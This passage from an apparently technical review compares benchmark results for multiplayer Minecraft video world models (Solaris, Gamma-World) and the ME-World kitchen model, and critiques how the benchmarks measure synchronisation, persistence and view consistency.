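| Movement matches in both views | 20 | 100.00 | 44.40 | 75.00 | 0.00 |
| State synchronisation | 120 | 86.67 | 36.67 | 32.50 | 8.33 |
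| State persistence | 50 | 86.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Both players see the same building | 75 | 89.33 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Building has the right size and direction | 75 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Concurrent placement | 30 | 83.33 | 3.33 | 16.67 | 0.00 |
| Colours match on a later visit | 20 | 81.52 | 6.07 | 1.77 | 2.74 |
| Building is the same on a later visit | 20 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
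| Average | 495 | 91.69 | 21.39 | 20.88 | 10.06 |

The two multiplayer models are effectively tied overall. Their averages differ by about half a point, and a single one of the 20 cases for matching movement can shift the average by that much, since all ten capabilities are weighted equally. Both models did much better than the single-player variant on synchronisation, which is good evidence that generating the views together helps. All three are so far below the game engine on persistence that small scoring errors could not explain the gap.

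The scores for concurrent placement correspond to five passes for two-player Solaris, one for Gamma-World, none for the single-player variant and 25 for the engine. If two equally good models passed six cases between them, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about a fifth of the time, so the scores are only weak evidence that Solaris handles simultaneous placement better than Gamma-World.

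### What the failures look like

When control isolation fails, a player's view turns or shifts even though that player has received no command. When synchronisation fails, a block can disappear from only one view. Two-player Solaris sometimes draws a floating or incomplete block, or draws a block at different times in the two views. Gamma-World sometimes puts a block in the wrong place, or destroys one when the command was to place one.

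In one example of the persistence test, both versions of Solaris lost both the edit and the cross that marked its location. Gamma-World kept the cross but lost the edit. In one example of concurrent placement, the single-player variant gave each player a block in that player's own colour, so the two views showed different worlds. Two-player Solaris produced more similar views, though its block could still have the wrong material.

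Many of these tests can fail before they measure the intended capability. If the first player's block never appears, or the camera turns too little for the block to leave the view, the second player's return doesn't test memory. Xu and colleagues found both problems and warn that some apparent memory failures are really failures to move or build.

Suppose one model creates the block in 20% of cases and keeps it in 40% of those, while another creates it in 80% and keeps it in 10% of those. Both pass 8% of the persistence cases, but the first needs better control and the second better memory. Reporting how often the first action succeeded, and the pass rate among those cases, would separate the two problems. A tester could also start the model from real frames that already show the block.

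The overall average counts some of these failures more than once. In 75 cases, one player removes an obstacle to reveal a building that the other can already see. If the obstacle stays in place, the model gets zero on two scores, one for showing the same building and one for showing it at the right size and direction.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The game engine keeps one world for both players, so its lost points probably come from the recordings or the scoring. It failed 5 of 30 concurrent placement cases, possibly because the judge misread a picture or the target was hidden. The colour score need not reach 100, because it compares two separate recordings of the engine.

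The control-isolation score is the hardest to interpret. The single-player variant appears to generate each player's view separately, so one player's action should be unable to affect the other's view. Yet it scored 41.01, about the same as the two-player version. This suggests that many of the lost points come from varying responses to the same command, not from one player's controls affecting the other. The benchmark excludes cases where the response varies too much between repeated runs, but it does not subtract the variation that remains.

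Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of videos. Three people judged each of 300 comparisons, drawn from five cases per capability. The correlation between the human and automatic rankings averaged 0.95, but was only 0.63 for control isolation. These results support the broad ranking, but each correlation covers only four systems, one of which is the real game. The correlations also don't measure how often the automated judge is right about a single case.

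Concurrent placement also tests whether the two players' views agree more than whether the model has learned the game's rules. A model can pass by showing two blocks in both views even if the engine would have allowed only one. Both players act in every case, so the test cannot give an interaction contrast. Adding three runs of each scene would fix this: one where only the first player acts, one where only the second acts, and one where neither does. The benchmark is also limited to two players and to Minecraft, where blocks and materials are easier to check than most things in a real street or kitchen.

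### The Solaris and ME-World tests

The tests released with Solaris are simpler. In the building test, for example, Savva and colleagues ask the judge only whether the watching player can see a structure, so a structure with the wrong shape or material would still pass. MultiWorldBench checks the number, place and material of the blocks. On real game footage, the judge in the Solaris tests was right in 93% to 100% of episodes, depending on the test.

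A test's name can also be misleading. The Solaris memory test checks whether the players see each other again after both turn away, whereas MultiWorldBench's persistence test checks whether an edited block is still there. Solaris's scores of 37.5% and 2.00 on these tests are therefore not directly comparable. Savva and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their scores by running the judge three times on the same videos, so their margins of error don't reflect how much the scores would vary with new videos.

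In most of the Solaris tests, one player acts while the other stands still. In the rest, both players turn, which does not change the shared world. The tests can therefore show whether an action appears in another player's view, but not whether the model predicts what happens when two actions combine.

Two views generated by ME-World, the first-person video model from *Multi-Agent Egocentric World Model with Fine-Grained Embodied Interaction*, may agree only because the model received the same pictures of the room for both. The researchers therefore measure environment consistency only in areas that those pictures do not cover. A separate update score compares the views in areas that have changed since the pictures, such as where someone has moved a frying pan. The test set has 100 real clips of people working together in kitchens and 100 synthetic clips of other interactions. On the synthetic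 clips, the researchers also check that each person keeps the same appearance.

They checked the scores by adding errors to one of the two views in 100 clips. Changing areas that the supplied pictures did not cover lowered the environment score by 0.091, to 0.377, and the update score by only 0.019. Changing areas where an interaction had altered the scene lowered the update score by 0.147, to 0.320, and the environment score by 0.059. This is good evidence that the scores detect disagreements between the views and can partly distinguish the two kinds.

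However, the update score treats roughly the fifth of each frame's background that differs most from the supplied pictures as changed, even if nothing has happened there. If both generated views leave the frying pan where it was, they agree with each other and may score well even though the model has missed the interaction. The researchers also compare the generated videos with the real ones, but the pan fills so little of the picture that missing its movement would barely affect the average.
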